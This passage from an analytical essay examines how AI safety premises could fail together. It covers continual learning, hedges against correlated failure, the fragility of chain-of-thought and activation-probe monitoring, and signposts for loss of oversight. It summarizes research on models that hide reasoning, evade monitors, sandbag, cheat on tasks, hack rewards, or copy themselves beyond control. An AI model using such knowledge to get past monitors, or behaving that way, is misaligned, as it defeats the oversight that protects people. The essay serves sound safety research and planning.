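The effect on continuity is less clear. Silver and Sutton believe today's technology is already a sufficient foundation, which suggests a gradual transition. They also expect slow physical experiments to limit the pace of change, since a drug trial takes time however clever its designer is. That limit would be weak in mathematics and software, where an agent can run millions of trials without physical experiments.

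Investors have begun to back the idea. According to a blog post also called *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has left Google DeepMind to found a company named Ineffable Intelligence, with reported seed funding of about $1 billion. This is small next to the hundreds of billions of dollars that Shah and colleagues say further scaling would require. Even if the company succeeded, that would probably not count as a paradigm shift under Google DeepMind's definition, which includes AlphaGo as an example of the current paradigm.

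### When the weights keep changing after the test

Both visions include continual learning, in which a model keeps adjusting its weights while people use it. Byrnes says that open-ended learning needs new ideas, a way to select the good ones, and a way to build on them indefinitely. In 2025, he thought public models did not have this combination to any significant degree. They could accumulate ideas within a session, but lasting changes required another round of training by the developer.

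A safety test examines one set of weights. If those weights then change, the developer has evidence about a model that no longer exists. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each week of learning has an independent 1% chance of changing an agent enough to overturn a test result. The chance that the result is out of date after a year is

$$1 - 0.99^{52} \approx 0.41$$

If 1,000 customers each had a copy that learned separately, the result would be wrong for about ten of them after the first week.

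The elicitation premise would fail even without sandbagging. As Byrnes points out in *Foom & Doom 1*, an AI might not understand something when testers ask about it and then work it out later. In the auditing-game remedy, testers briefly train a model on correct answers. This could reveal an ability the model was hiding, but not one it had yet to acquire. Testers would have to establish what an agent could learn with a given amount of experience, which is much harder than establishing what it can already do. A memory stored as vectors already raises a milder form of the problem.

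Continual learning would also threaten the generalization premise. A model normally meets a new situation because the world has changed or because someone has used it for a new purpose, but a continual learner can create one itself by thinking of new options. Byrnes warns that a continual learner's motives could shift as its understanding changes, even if they were good to begin with. Google DeepMind's plan leaves "goal drift" to future work.

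Monitors would also become outdated, since a probe trained on last month's activations might be inaccurate on this month's. The continuity premise could still hold in a narrow sense if abilities grew smoothly with experience. But much of that growth would happen after release, so a forecaster who counted only the computation used in the developer's training runs would miss it.

Continual learning helps in one respect. A fixed model can repeat the same mistake for as long as people use it, but a continual learner gets feedback on each new action and can adjust. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes argues that this makes goal misgeneralization unimportant in most situations. His exceptions are irreversible actions, such as an agent copying itself out of its developer's control or editing its own reward, and cases where an agent deliberately avoids an experience that would change its goals, as a person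 might avoid an addictive drug. These exceptions include many of the actions that safety researchers worry about most.

### How much would carry over?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered Byrnes in a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*. He expects any move towards MuZero-like systems to be gradual, probably with language models as components, and weak versions to appear before powerful ones. He says standard measures of progress showed no large break when the field moved from game-playing agents to language models. He also thinks training on human feedback, the study of model internals, and AI control would all transfer to the new systems.

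Greenblatt accepts that the two kinds of system can be very different to align, which narrows the dispute. Smooth progress on benchmarks therefore doesn't show that safety evidence still applies after the transition. Byrnes's objection is strongest for training on human feedback. In language models, that training makes small adjustments to behaviour learned in pre-training, and developers often add a penalty for changing the model too much. With stronger optimisation, the model may find nonsense that happens to score well. In a brain-like AI, reward would have to build all the behaviour from scratch, so small adjustments would not be enough.

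Some findings have survived a change of approach before. In the 2010s, researchers collected cases of game-playing agents that exploited their rewards, including one that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing. Byrnes recalls that this worry went out of fashion when chatbots arrived. Outcome-based training has since revived it, and the old examples now look prescient. But they were warnings that a kind of failure was possible, and such evidence depends on fewer things staying the same than evidence that a system is safe.

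The table gives a rough judgement of how much of today's safety evidence would still apply after a move to agents that learn mainly from experience. The entries are inferences, since nobody has seen such a change with systems this capable.

| Evidence or method | What it relies on | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of thought are usually readable | Pre-training on human text | Mostly lost |
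| Trends in capability | Earlier models trained in the same way | Forecasters start again with few data points |
| Probes | Access to activations and labelled examples | The technique survives, but researchers must retrain the probes |
| Low scores on dangerous tasks | Weights that stay as tested | Expire as the agent learns |
| Limits on what an agent can reach | Secure computer systems | Mostly survive, unless abilities jump |

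Methods carry over better than results after a larger change of paradigm, which favours Greenblatt's view if the change is slow enough for researchers to apply the methods again. If the change is as fast as Byrnes expects, they would have little time to do so.

This disagreement can change the estimated probability that all four premises fail together by a factor of about ten, even between people who agree on how likely the shift is. Suppose that two people both give a new paradigm a 5% chance of arriving within some period, and both assume that the premises would then fail independently of one another. One thinks each premise would have a 90% chance of failing, and so puts the probability that the paradigm arrives and breaks all four at $0.05 \times 0.9^4$, or 3.3%. The other expects enough to carry over to reduce each premise's chance of failing to 50%, and gets 0.3%.

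## Which hedges still work when several premises fail at once?

A hedge against joint failure is useful only if it works after the premises have failed. Developers should therefore judge it by how well it would work if the common cause occurred, rather than by its average reliability, which mostly reflects the ordinary conditions in which they need it least.

Take the invented example in which a change in AI development has a 20% chance of happening and all four premises fail together 8.2% of the time. Suppose that a joint failure leads to disaster unless one further hedge works. Hedge A, perhaps a monitor that researchers tuned on today's models, works 90% of the time without the change but only 20% of the time with it. Hedge B, perhaps a strict limit on what AI agents can reach, works 60% of the time either way. The average reliability of hedge A is

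$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.76$$

Hedge A leaves a 6.6% chance of total failure, twice as much as hedge B's 3.3%. Nearly all joint failures happen because of the change, and hedge A then fails 80% of the time. An analyst who assumed that each hedge fails independently of the premises would multiply the 8.2% chance of joint failure by the hedge's average failure rate. That would give 2.0% for A and 3.3% for B, so the analyst would wrongly choose A.

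| Measure | Average reliability | Total failure, if independent | Total failure, with the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Hedge A | 76% | 2.0% | 6.6% |
| Hedge B | 60% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Halving the chance of the change | – | – | 4.1% |
| Hedge B and halving together | – | – | 1.6% |

This ranking can hold even when the change has a weaker effect than in the example. If a share $s$ of joint failures comes from the change, hedge A fails in $0.1 + 0.7s$ of them, and B is better whenever $s$ exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. In the earlier variant, where the change raised each premise's chance of failure only from 17.5% to 30%, $s$ is about 68%, so B is still better.

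Hedge A works better than hedge B when only one premise fails, because most single failures happen without the change. The chance that exactly one premise fails and the hedge fails too is 1.8% with A and 5.7% with B. Hedge B works better once two premises fail. A developer worried mainly about isolated faults could reasonably choose A, as long as nobody counted it as protection against a joint failure.

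Halving the chance of the change protects against total failure as well as a hedge that works half the time when the change happens. It also lowers each premise's chance of failing from 20% to 12.5%, so it prevents many smaller failures that a last-resort hedge would not prevent.

Hedge A's 20% success rate after the change is the most important number and the hardest to measure. Researchers can learn from ordinary use that the hedge works 90% of the time without the change, but this gives them almost no information about how often it works afterward. To estimate that, they have to imitate the change, for example by training a model much further and then checking whether the old monitor still works.

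### Protecting a premise and preparing for its failure

Military planners distinguish between these two kinds of measure. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. Much as in the key-assumptions check, planners first find the assumptions that could fail and choose signs to watch for. They then define shaping actions, which try to control whether an assumption fails, and hedging actions, which prepare the organisation for the failure. Dewar's later book of the same title gives the example of someone with an unreliable car and a dinner reservation. Repairing the car is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbour's is a hedging action.

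Keeping an AI model's reasoning in text is a shaping action for the monitorability premise because it changes the probability of the cause of failure. Developing a monitor that doesn't need the text is a hedging action, which changes what happens after that cause occurs. People often call both of them hedges, but they affect different parts of the risk calculation.

Dewar, Builder and colleagues recommend finding hedging actions by describing a plausible world in which the assumption has already failed, then planning for that world. They cite Shell, which imagined that a reformed Soviet Union might sell cheap gas to Europe. Shell worked harder to cut the cost of a planned gas platform, and avoided buying other oil companies while prices were high. When oil prices later fell, it bought reserves at half what they had cost six months earlier. These were good hedges because Shell could benefit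 from them even if it was wrong about the Soviet Union.

The method needs adjusting for joint failure. Dewar and colleagues advise planners to consider failed assumptions one at a time, because $M$ assumptions can fail in $2^M - 1$ combinations, but they allow exceptions where a particular combination clearly needs special attention. Joint failure of the alignment premises seems a fair exception, because four premises can fail in only 15 combinations and a suspected common cause indicates which combinations to plan for first.

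They also warn that a badly handled hedge can weaken a shaping action. For example, someone facing a wild animal should stand still and look fierce (the shaping action), and backing away to get a head start (the hedge) may provoke an attack. Similarly, an AI company with a promising new monitor might feel freer to give up readable reasoning. The planning method's developers acknowledge that the evidence for it is modest. They judge it by whether planners find it useful, since nothing done in the short term could prove that it works.

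### Which alignment techniques share weaknesses?

In October 2025, Dung and Mai published the most direct attempt to find out which alignment techniques would fail together. They define a failure mode as a condition in which a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing to provide safety, and they consider seven:

- Cost: companies are unwilling or unable to accept the expense or lost performance.
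- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or its abilities jump.
- Deception: models learn early in training to pretend to be aligned.
- Collusion: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against their overseers.
- Emergent misalignment: narrow training on something bad causes broad misbehaviour.
- Hard checking: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
- Generalization: models carry what they learned in alignment training into new situations in dangerous ways.

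They then asked of each technique whether it was prone to each of these. The table gives their ratings:

| Technique | How it is meant to work | Prone to |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate outputs, and training favours the ones they prefer | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, hard checking, generalization |
| AI feedback | A model rates outputs against written principles | The same five, and collusion |
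| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same five, and collusion |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, hard checking, generalization; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalization |
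| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, then trains a stronger system on the results | Cost, generalization |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalization overlap most, with five weaknesses in common. They are also the easiest to adopt, because all three fit the way companies already train models. A developer who combined them would have much less protection than three independent techniques would provide. Six of the seven techniques depend on alignment training generalizing safely, which is close to the generalization premise. At least four are vulnerable to very high or suddenly rising capabilities, which would strain the continuity premise.

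Dung and Mai recommend giving priority to techniques that fail under different conditions from the leading ones, even if they fail more often on their own. The same reasoning favours hedge B. They are particularly interested in combining debate with representation engineering, since by their ratings the only definite weakness the two share is generalization. This pairing is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on either technique being enough when the other fails, and debate's resistance to deception rests on formal results under idealised assumptions. Dung and Mai know of no highly capable general system trained through debate.

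The ratings come from arguments and published research, not from experiments. They show whether a weakness exists, but not how likely it is or how often two techniques would fail on the same model, so they can't be used to calculate a correlation. Some are also debatable. Dung and Mai rate iterated amplification as resistant to deception and collusion in their table, but argue in the text that it may be prone to both. They call the analysis exploratory, and it leaves out monitoring, safety tests and restrictions on what models can do, which are the measures a developer would most likely rely on once alignment training had failed.

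### Keeping reasoning in text

The most direct way to shape development is to avoid designs that move reasoning out of text. *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests that a developer might reject a change that made a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. Korbak and colleagues add that if monitorability declined during training, a developer could return to an earlier version of the model. Both treat monitorability as one consideration among several. Korbak and colleagues worry that an unconditional promise to protect the chain of thought could rule out better safety methods, such as rewarding a model for reasoning well.

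A company might give up little at first by refusing a design such as looped models, which are estimated to save roughly 7% to 18% of training computation. But it would give up those savings alone, while everyone would share the benefit of its refusal. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from the AI policy institute IAPS, calls this a coordination problem and proposes solving it through voluntary agreements, national policies and international agreements.

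Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a switch to reasoning in vectors accounts for half of the 20% chance of the change, and other developments, such as heavier outcome-based training, account for the rest. A completely effective agreement to keep reasoning in text would then halve the 20% to 10%, which gives the 4.1% shown in the table.

Monitoring can also get worse while models keep reasoning in text. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that leading models given irrelevant filler tokens could use the extra computing steps to work on a problem, leaving no readable trace. More troublingly, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitors sometimes missed what had influenced a model even on tasks where the model needed its written reasoning. The behaviours were harmless and the models had at most 31 billion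 parameters, but the case for monitoring dangerous plans relies heavily on models needing to write out their reasoning. An agreement about architecture would therefore protect a condition for monitorability, but developers would still have to check whether monitoring works.

### Backup checks that don't need the text

Activation probes are the obvious backup to reading a model's written reasoning, and they sometimes find what that reasoning leaves out. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports experiments in which a probe could detect that a model was already confident of its answer while the model kept writing reasoning that didn't disclose it.

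Probes are also cheap to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probe made slightly fewer errors than a language model doing the same job, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of cases where the probe was uncertain to a language model reduced errors further, though the margins of error were wide. But probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers redesigned them, and determined attackers could still get past the improved versions. So using a probe as a hedge relies on the premise that it will generalize to inputs unlike its training data. These probes also detect harmful requests from users, which is easier than detecting a model's own hidden plans.

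It is unclear how independent a probe is of the text. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to detect when a hint or a planted instruction had changed a model's answer. Some monitors used the internal states from the original run, while others used only the states from when the same model reread the conversation in an altered form.

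Oldfield and colleagues score monitors by the probability that they rank a randomly chosen bad case above a randomly chosen good one, so guessing scores 0.5. On the hint task, monitors with the model's original internal states scored 0.96 to 0.98 across four models, and monitors that saw the same words in a different format scored 0.95 to 0.97. Across all the tests, the original states added at most 0.014 to the score of the best alternative. Most of the evidence could therefore be recovered from the conversation, and a probe could miss much of what a text monitor missed. The original states helped more when rewording the prompt would have changed the model's behaviour. The models wrote no reasoning and the behaviours were simple, so a concealed plan might give a different result.

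A probe might stop working after the change that makes it necessary. Two experiments imitated part of that change by training models further. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that the accuracy of probes on small models fell almost to chance within 1,500 steps of continued training. The information was still there, but the models represented it differently. Dingeto used matched activations from before and after the training to calculate a correction, which restored the probes in all nine cases without new labelled examples.

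In the second experiment, reported in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), researchers trained a Mistral model against probes for harmful answers. After 400 updates, the original probe scored 0.30, which means it tended to rank harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. New probes fitted to the changed model scored between 0.83 and 0.87.

A finished probe therefore looks like hedge A, since heavy further training can break it without warning. The ability to refit probes quickly looks more like hedge B. It requires more from the developer, who needs access to each new version of the model, a supply of good examples and enough time to refit before the model does anything important. A sudden jump in capability could leave no time for refitting, and if a model kept learning after release, its probes would need refitting for as long as people used it.

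Developers also need some checks that they never use in training. In a summary of *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor recommends holding back the most informative and fragile checks, and choosing ones that would not fail for the same reasons as those used in training. A probe used to train a model is poor evidence that the training worked. When a model's reasoning and activations are both unreliable, monitoring its actions still provides a minimum level of oversight, but only for obviously harmful actions.

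### Training models to be easier to monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, take a different approach. They add a stage of training that makes the chain of thought more informative about what the model then does. The model makes $n$ attempts at a prompt, each with its own reasoning and output, and the reasoning in attempt $i$ earns the reward

$$r_i = \frac{1}{\ell_i}\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar{p}_i}, \qquad \bar{p}_i = \frac{p_{i1} + p_{i2} + \dots + p_{in}}{n}$$

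Here $p_{ik}$ is the probability that the model would produce output $i$ after the reasoning from attempt $k$, $\bar{p}_i$ is the average of these probabilities, and $\ell_i$ is the output's length. The reward is high if the output is much more likely after its own reasoning than after the reasoning from the other attempts. Suppose there are four attempts, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the output is 2.9 times as likely after its own reasoning as it is on average. If the output were equally likely after all four, the reasoning would be no help in predicting it, and the reward would be zero.

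A model could cheat by inventing a private code that links its reasoning to its outputs. To discourage this, the training also penalises the model if a given piece of reasoning starts to lead to different outputs. The training doesn't use a monitor, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade.

Anwar and colleagues tested the method on models whose reasoning they had deliberately made worse:

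| What had damaged the reasoning | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Training to reason briefly | Monitorability below the original level | 56% of the loss recovered on one science test, with 80% of the saving in length kept |
| Training to cheat on programming tasks and evade a monitor | Monitor caught 1.4% of cheating | Monitor caught 37.4% |
| Training on documents that led the model to deny product defects and hide its reasons | Monitor caught 39.5% of deceptive answers | Monitor caught 93.1% |

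The model also cheated on fewer programming attempts, down from 86% to 27%, partly because it switched to reasoning that led to correct programs. On undamaged models, the method made unsafe answers easier to predict from both the text and the activations. In one safety test, a probe's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe answers, rose from 71% to 80%.

The method's main drawback is that it makes reasoning longer. On a test of ethical judgement, the average chain of thought grew from 33 sentences to 61, which gives companies a reason to skip the training or to shorten the reasoning again later. Anwar and colleagues used test models with known faults, and have not yet shown that the gains last through further training or extend to stronger agents whose faults arose naturally. The method also needs written reasoning, so it is better suited to repairing damage from outcome-based training than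 to coping with a move to reasoning in vectors.

Dingeto's method could help with the latter. While the model trains, small extra classifiers read chosen content from its activations, and the model learns to keep that content readable. On a model with 160 million parameters, new probes then scored 0.97 to 0.99 for 64 chosen words, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without the training. Perplexity rose by about 1%, which might be due to chance. However, the developer has to choose the content in advance, and detecting particular words is much less than detecting a plan.

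### Should researchers concentrate or diversify?

None of these measures would help much with a system that learned like a brain or mainly from its own experience. Researchers could prepare now by studying how to align such systems, but they would waste most of that effort if the current paradigm continued.

The argument for concentrating on today's paradigm is that it is the most likely to matter. Suppose it has a 95% chance of remaining dominant, and that work on one paradigm has no value under another. Because the odds are 95 to 5, moving a researcher to the alternative is then worthwhile only if that person would reduce the danger under that paradigm by more than 19 times as much as they would under today's. Working on today's paradigm also lets researchers test their ideas on real systems. And if Greenblatt is right that any transition will be gradual and that many methods will carry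 over, researchers can wait to work on a new paradigm until they know what its systems look like.

The opposing case begins with the small benefit of diversifying within one paradigm. In the worked example, hedge A leaves a 6.6% chance of total failure. Adding a second hedge of the same kind lowers this to 5.2% at best, and leaves it at 6.6% if the two always fail together. Adding hedge B instead lowers it to 2.6%. By Dung and Mai's ratings, a company that adds AI feedback to human feedback is adding a second hedge of the same kind.

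The first few people in a neglected field may also achieve far more than the next few in a crowded one. If each additional researcher's contribution is inversely proportional to the number already there, and the danger is similar in both cases, the best division of effort matches the probabilities. Even at 19-to-1 odds against the alternative paradigm, 5 of every 100 researchers would work on it and 95 on the current one.

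A fast transition could justify more than 5. Byrnes forecasts at most two years from first results to superintelligence, which would leave little time to start a research field. People who expect a slow transition can reasonably prepare less, so this disagreement is largely about how much warning there will be.

Funding is another obstacle. Scientist AI has few of the weaknesses in Dung and Mai's table, but they expect it to perform much worse than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. They doubt that private companies would fund it and suggest publicly funded projects. They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve in case conditions change. A reserve method doesn't need to compete with today's models, but researchers would have to develop it far enough that a company could adopt it in time.

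The strongest argument for concentration may be that some weaknesses are shared so widely that fixing them is better than working around them. Dung and Mai's own ratings make generalization an obvious target, and a real advance there would improve six of their seven techniques. This supports keeping most researchers on current systems and favoring work that would still be useful after a change, such as refitting monitors or securing the computers that agents use.

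### The capacity to slow down or stop

Stopping development doesn't require anyone to read a model's reasoning, elicit its abilities or predict how it will generalize. It therefore relies less on the four premises than any technical hedge does. Dung and Mai reach a similar view for a different reason. They conclude that political means of controlling the rise in capabilities could be extremely valuable, because most of the techniques they studied could fail if capabilities rose too far or too fast.

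Some leading developers want this capacity to exist. Fortune (2026) reports that in late July, staff of rival companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Google DeepMind's Anca Dragan. The statement is evidence of support for having the option, but it doesn't commit the companies to using it.

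Preparing for a pause has much smaller downsides than pausing. A long pause would delay the benefits of AI, and a company or country that paused alone could fall behind. Preparation mostly means agreeing on rules and working out how to verify that others follow them. Dewar and colleagues argue that planners should act now if the time between the first warning and the failure is likely to be shorter than the time the action takes. International agreements can take years, while a new generation of models can arrive within months, so preparation has to begin before the first warning.

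A pause depends on people's willingness to order one, which competition could weaken. A race that pushed companies into opaque designs would also make each of them more reluctant to stop, so the capacity to pause would fail under the same conditions as the technical safeguards. Rules agreed before the race intensified would be less vulnerable to this pressure than a decision left to each company. The rules would also need a trigger that still works when the premises have failed, because a company that waits for a failed safety test or an incriminating chain of thought might never see one.

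## What would give early warning of a joint failure?

A signpost is an observable sign, chosen in advance, that a premise is weakening. Signposts that track a possible common cause can give more warning than signposts that track each premise separately, because a company knows that it is trying a new architecture or training method well before anyone knows how the resulting model will behave.

The evidence arrives in a rough order. As Sheffield and colleagues note, a developer can work out a model's opaque serial depth before training begins. Perplexity becomes measurable during pre-training, and control over the chain of thought becomes measurable during reinforcement learning. Tests of behaviour come later, and incidents in real use come last. Later signs are better evidence of danger but leave less time to respond.

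An early sign will sometimes be wrong. In the invented example, a change in AI development has a 20% chance of happening and all four premises fail together 8.2% of the time. Suppose a signpost gives an alarm in 90% of cases where the change has happened and 10% of cases where it hasn't. After an alarm, the probability of the change is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69$$

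The chance that all four premises fail then rises to about 28%. That is ample reason to retest a model, but not enough to conclude that the premises have failed.

Signposts for single premises are still useful because, in the same example, when one premise fails, the chance of failure for each of the others rises from 20% to 65%. A company that discovers its tests missed an ability should recheck its monitors and its training at once, and relax only if it finds a cause that affects only the tests.

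### How oversight could erode

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, AISI, May 2026) is the broadest survey of what to watch. It rates the likelihood and severity of more than twenty ways oversight could degrade, drawing on a literature review and 25 interviews with people in AI companies, governments, nonprofits and universities. "Likely" means a 55% to 75% chance that a problem reaches the listed severity before AI fully automates AI research. The highest of the four severity grades means a problem would substantially compromise a source of oversight and leave no clear fallback. The ratings do not cover systems far beyond human ability.

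Rating each problem separately doesn't establish how likely the problems are to occur together. Suppose each of five problems has a 55% chance of occurring. If they are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is 98%, and the chance that all five occur is 5%. If a single cause produces all of them or none, both chances are 55%. This is why Taylor's request for research into which monitoring methods fail for the same reasons is so important for early warning.

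UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says existing methods largely work well on today's systems. But it adds that the pressures on these methods could compound, and that some losses could go unnoticed because developers don't routinely track many of the relevant properties.

The experts disagreed about several things that affect which signposts deserve most attention:

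- Will latent reasoning replace reasoning in text? If so, one of the strongest current sources of oversight would disappear.
- Can developers prevent harm by monitoring actions and blocking or reversing suspicious ones? If they can, losing readable reasoning is less serious.
- Do honeypots, which are staged opportunities to misbehave, reveal anything about a model's real motives? If they don't, good results on them are weak evidence that a model is safe to release.
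- If developers train a model to be honest or transparent, will it stay that way in real use?

*Loss of Oversight* recommends that developers state which properties their safety claims rely on and forecast whether those properties will last, so that safety arguments do not "silently expire". Evidence on models' control over their chains of thought shows how quickly such a property can change. In March 2026, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, GPT-5.4 Thinking could control only 0.3% of its chains of thought at a length of 10,000 characters. The accompanying study found that reinforcement learning reduced this control by more than a factor of ten.

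Astra came six months later. Its control was far greater and had risen during reinforcement learning. OpenAI tested Astra on shorter chains, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the reassuring finding about training clearly no longer applied. OpenAI noticed this because it had measured again.

### Redwood's reporting proposal

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) came out a week after Astra and directly addresses a possible common cause of joint failure. It proposes that companies report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model they have that is at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier. This includes prototypes that no customer will ever use, partly because a company can abandon a bad design more easily at an early stage.

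Outside evaluators would verify the figures. Redwood thinks the evaluators might not need to see the architecture, since they could interview employees and give employees a way to report false statements. A company could also state depth as a multiple of an openly released model's depth, which would reveal less about its own model's design.

Depth describes how much hidden reasoning a design allows, so Redwood also suggests measuring how well models perform without writing out their reasoning. Evaluators would compare a model's score without a chain of thought to its overall score, using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 10-point rise in the overall score has usually come with a 6-point rise in the score without written reasoning. If a new design added 10 points overall and 12 without written reasoning, the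 second gain would be twice what the trend predicts. This would be a warning even if nobody outside the company knew how the design worked.

Companies would also run stress tests, in which a model does an ordinary task while secretly attempting a harmful one and a monitor tries to catch it. Testers would start by instructing the model to avoid detection, then improve the instruction, and finally train the model to evade the monitor, because it might be sandbagging in the earlier tests. Independent experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and publish their findings, perhaps every six months.

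Finally, each company would publish a policy explaining which architectures it considers risky, what evidence it would require before using one, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood would also like companies to disclose roughly how much of their research computing and how many of their researchers they devote to such architectures. That disclosure could give the earliest warning, because companies commit these resources before they have any results.

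No company appears to have adopted the whole proposal by early December 2026. OpenAI has come closest to the comparison of abilities, with a November study by Pachocki and colleagues of what lets models do more without writing. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released perplexity scores, as draganover notes. The outside review also has some precedent. Redwood Research has reviewed OpenAI's evidence about accidentally graded reasoning, and the nonprofit METR has reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes verified figures for depth.

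### Industry norms and warning levels

The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, had already proposed something weaker in January 2026. Its brief recommends that developers publish monitorability scores and use them in design decisions. It also recommends that, all else being equal, they avoid training chains of thought to look nice and prefer architectures that need text for long reasoning. The brief sets no score at which a company should stop and no outside check on the scores. It also does not recommend publishing the reasoning itself, since public scrutiny might tempt companies to tidy it. That is sensible for monitorability, but it means outsiders must rely on whatever scores a company chooses to report.

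The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* (February 2026) borrows a method called indications and warning from the intelligence community. An indicator is a behaviour that would suggest people are losing control of an AI system, and an indication is documented evidence that it is happening. The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goal misgeneralization, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour. The warning levels run from 0, where there are no indications, to 5, where people can no longer correct the system and it is causing large-scale harm.

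This scheme gives officials a shared vocabulary, and it covers combinations, since three indicators in a single case are one of the marks of level 4. But the indicators overlap. A model that hides an error to avoid replacement could count as deceptive, scheming and self-preserving at once, so three indicators might amount to one observation. The scheme also tracks behaviour, so its warnings come late. Level 1 applies only while indications stay within research. The Institute for Security and Technology says all seven indicators have also appeared in deployed systems, so by the scheme's definitions the world has already passed level 1.

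### A set of signposts

The table combines these ideas. Its review levels are all illustrative, and no company or regulator has adopted them. If one were crossed, the developer would treat its existing safety case as out of date until it had repeated the tests.

| What to measure | Premises it bears on | Illustrative level for a review | Who could observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque serial depth | Monitorability, elicitation | Twice that of the company's earlier models | The developer and any auditors it admits |
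| Ability without written reasoning, relative to overall ability | Monitorability, elicitation | Twice what the trend predicts | The developer and official testers; others if they can switch reasoning off |
| Control over the chain of thought | Monitorability, elicitation | 10% of chains of about 1,000 tokens | The developer; anyone, if the reasoning is visible |
| Computation used for outcome-based training | All four | Ten times the largest run in which anyone measured monitorability | The developer |
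| Learning or vector memories that persist between sessions | Elicitation, monitorability, generalization | Any wide use, even inside the company | The developer and its staff |
| Unspoken and spoken suspicion of being tested | Elicitation, generalization | Unspoken rate more than twice the spoken rate | The developer and testers with enough access |
| Share of research tasks that AI does mostly by itself | Continuity | Half | The developer |

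The last row is a sign that calendar time is shrinking, not that the continuity premise has broken. Automating more research could also make people worse at noticing problems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that automated results may be harder for people to understand, and that companies may employ fewer researchers who know the code well enough to spot mistakes.

Experts disagree widely about how much depth is dangerous, so the table uses a relative level. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a blog post from just before Astra's release, contrasts two views. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, has used 100,000 serial operations without readable text as the point where a model no longer relies mainly on text. He counts about 400 in one pass through GPT-3. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, replies that specialists in circuit complexity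 think a limit on depth is useful only if it is very low.

On the 2026 evidence, these signposts would have had mixed success. GPT-5.6 Sol, at 16.1%, would already have crossed the level for control over reasoning, one model before Astra. The warning on unwritten reasoning would have come only with Astra itself. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the system card, estimates that a model of Astra's general ability would have a horizon of 5 to 9 minutes on AISI's mathematics test, but AISI measured about 31 minutes.

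Pachocki has said publicly that the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If that is right, depth, the earliest signpost, would have given no warning of the clearest loss of monitorability so far, though Sheffield and colleagues think the public evidence is still consistent with greater depth having contributed significantly. A developer should therefore track perplexity and training as well as architecture. Levels chosen after the event are bound to fit it fairly well, so this exercise shows only that such signposts could have worked.

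### When the alarm depends on readable reasoning

Developers now get many of their warnings from reading a model's reasoning, so losing the ability to monitor that reasoning also damages the warning system. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) describes chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's main way to check how alignment generalizes, and says OpenAI's ability to rely on it is "progressively diminishing". Part of the reason is that models increasingly mix reasoning with messages and tool use, much of which OpenAI has to supervise. This makes it harder to keep training pressure off the reasoning.

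The damage is easy to miss because a weak alarm is quiet. Suppose a premise has a 20% chance of having failed, and an alarm sounds with probability $d$ if it has and 5% if it hasn't. If the alarm stays silent, the chance that the premise has failed is

$$\frac{0.2(1-d)}{0.2(1-d) + 0.8 \times 0.95}$$

If no warning appears, the chance falls from 20% to 2.6% when $d$ is 90%, but only to 15.6% when $d$ is 30%. Someone who kept using 90% after $d$ had dropped to 30% would therefore underestimate the chance by a factor of six.

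Developers can estimate $d$ by planting known faults in models, as AISI did in its auditing game, and checking how many their monitors find in each generation. However, planted faults may be easier to catch than natural ones. A fall in $d$ should prompt a review, and so should a missing result, as when AISI could not complete its tests of how well Astra might evade monitors during agentic tasks. Depth, perplexity and the amount of outcome-based training are useful warning signs because developers can measure them without reading a model's reasoning.

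### What outsiders can see

The measures that still work after a loss of monitorability are also the ones companies are most likely to keep secret. The public learned about Astra's reported loops from the technology publication The Information. Fortune (2026) then reported that the method kept part of the model's reasoning out of natural language, which alarmed safety experts. Pachocki called the reporting confused and gave the comparison with GPT-4.

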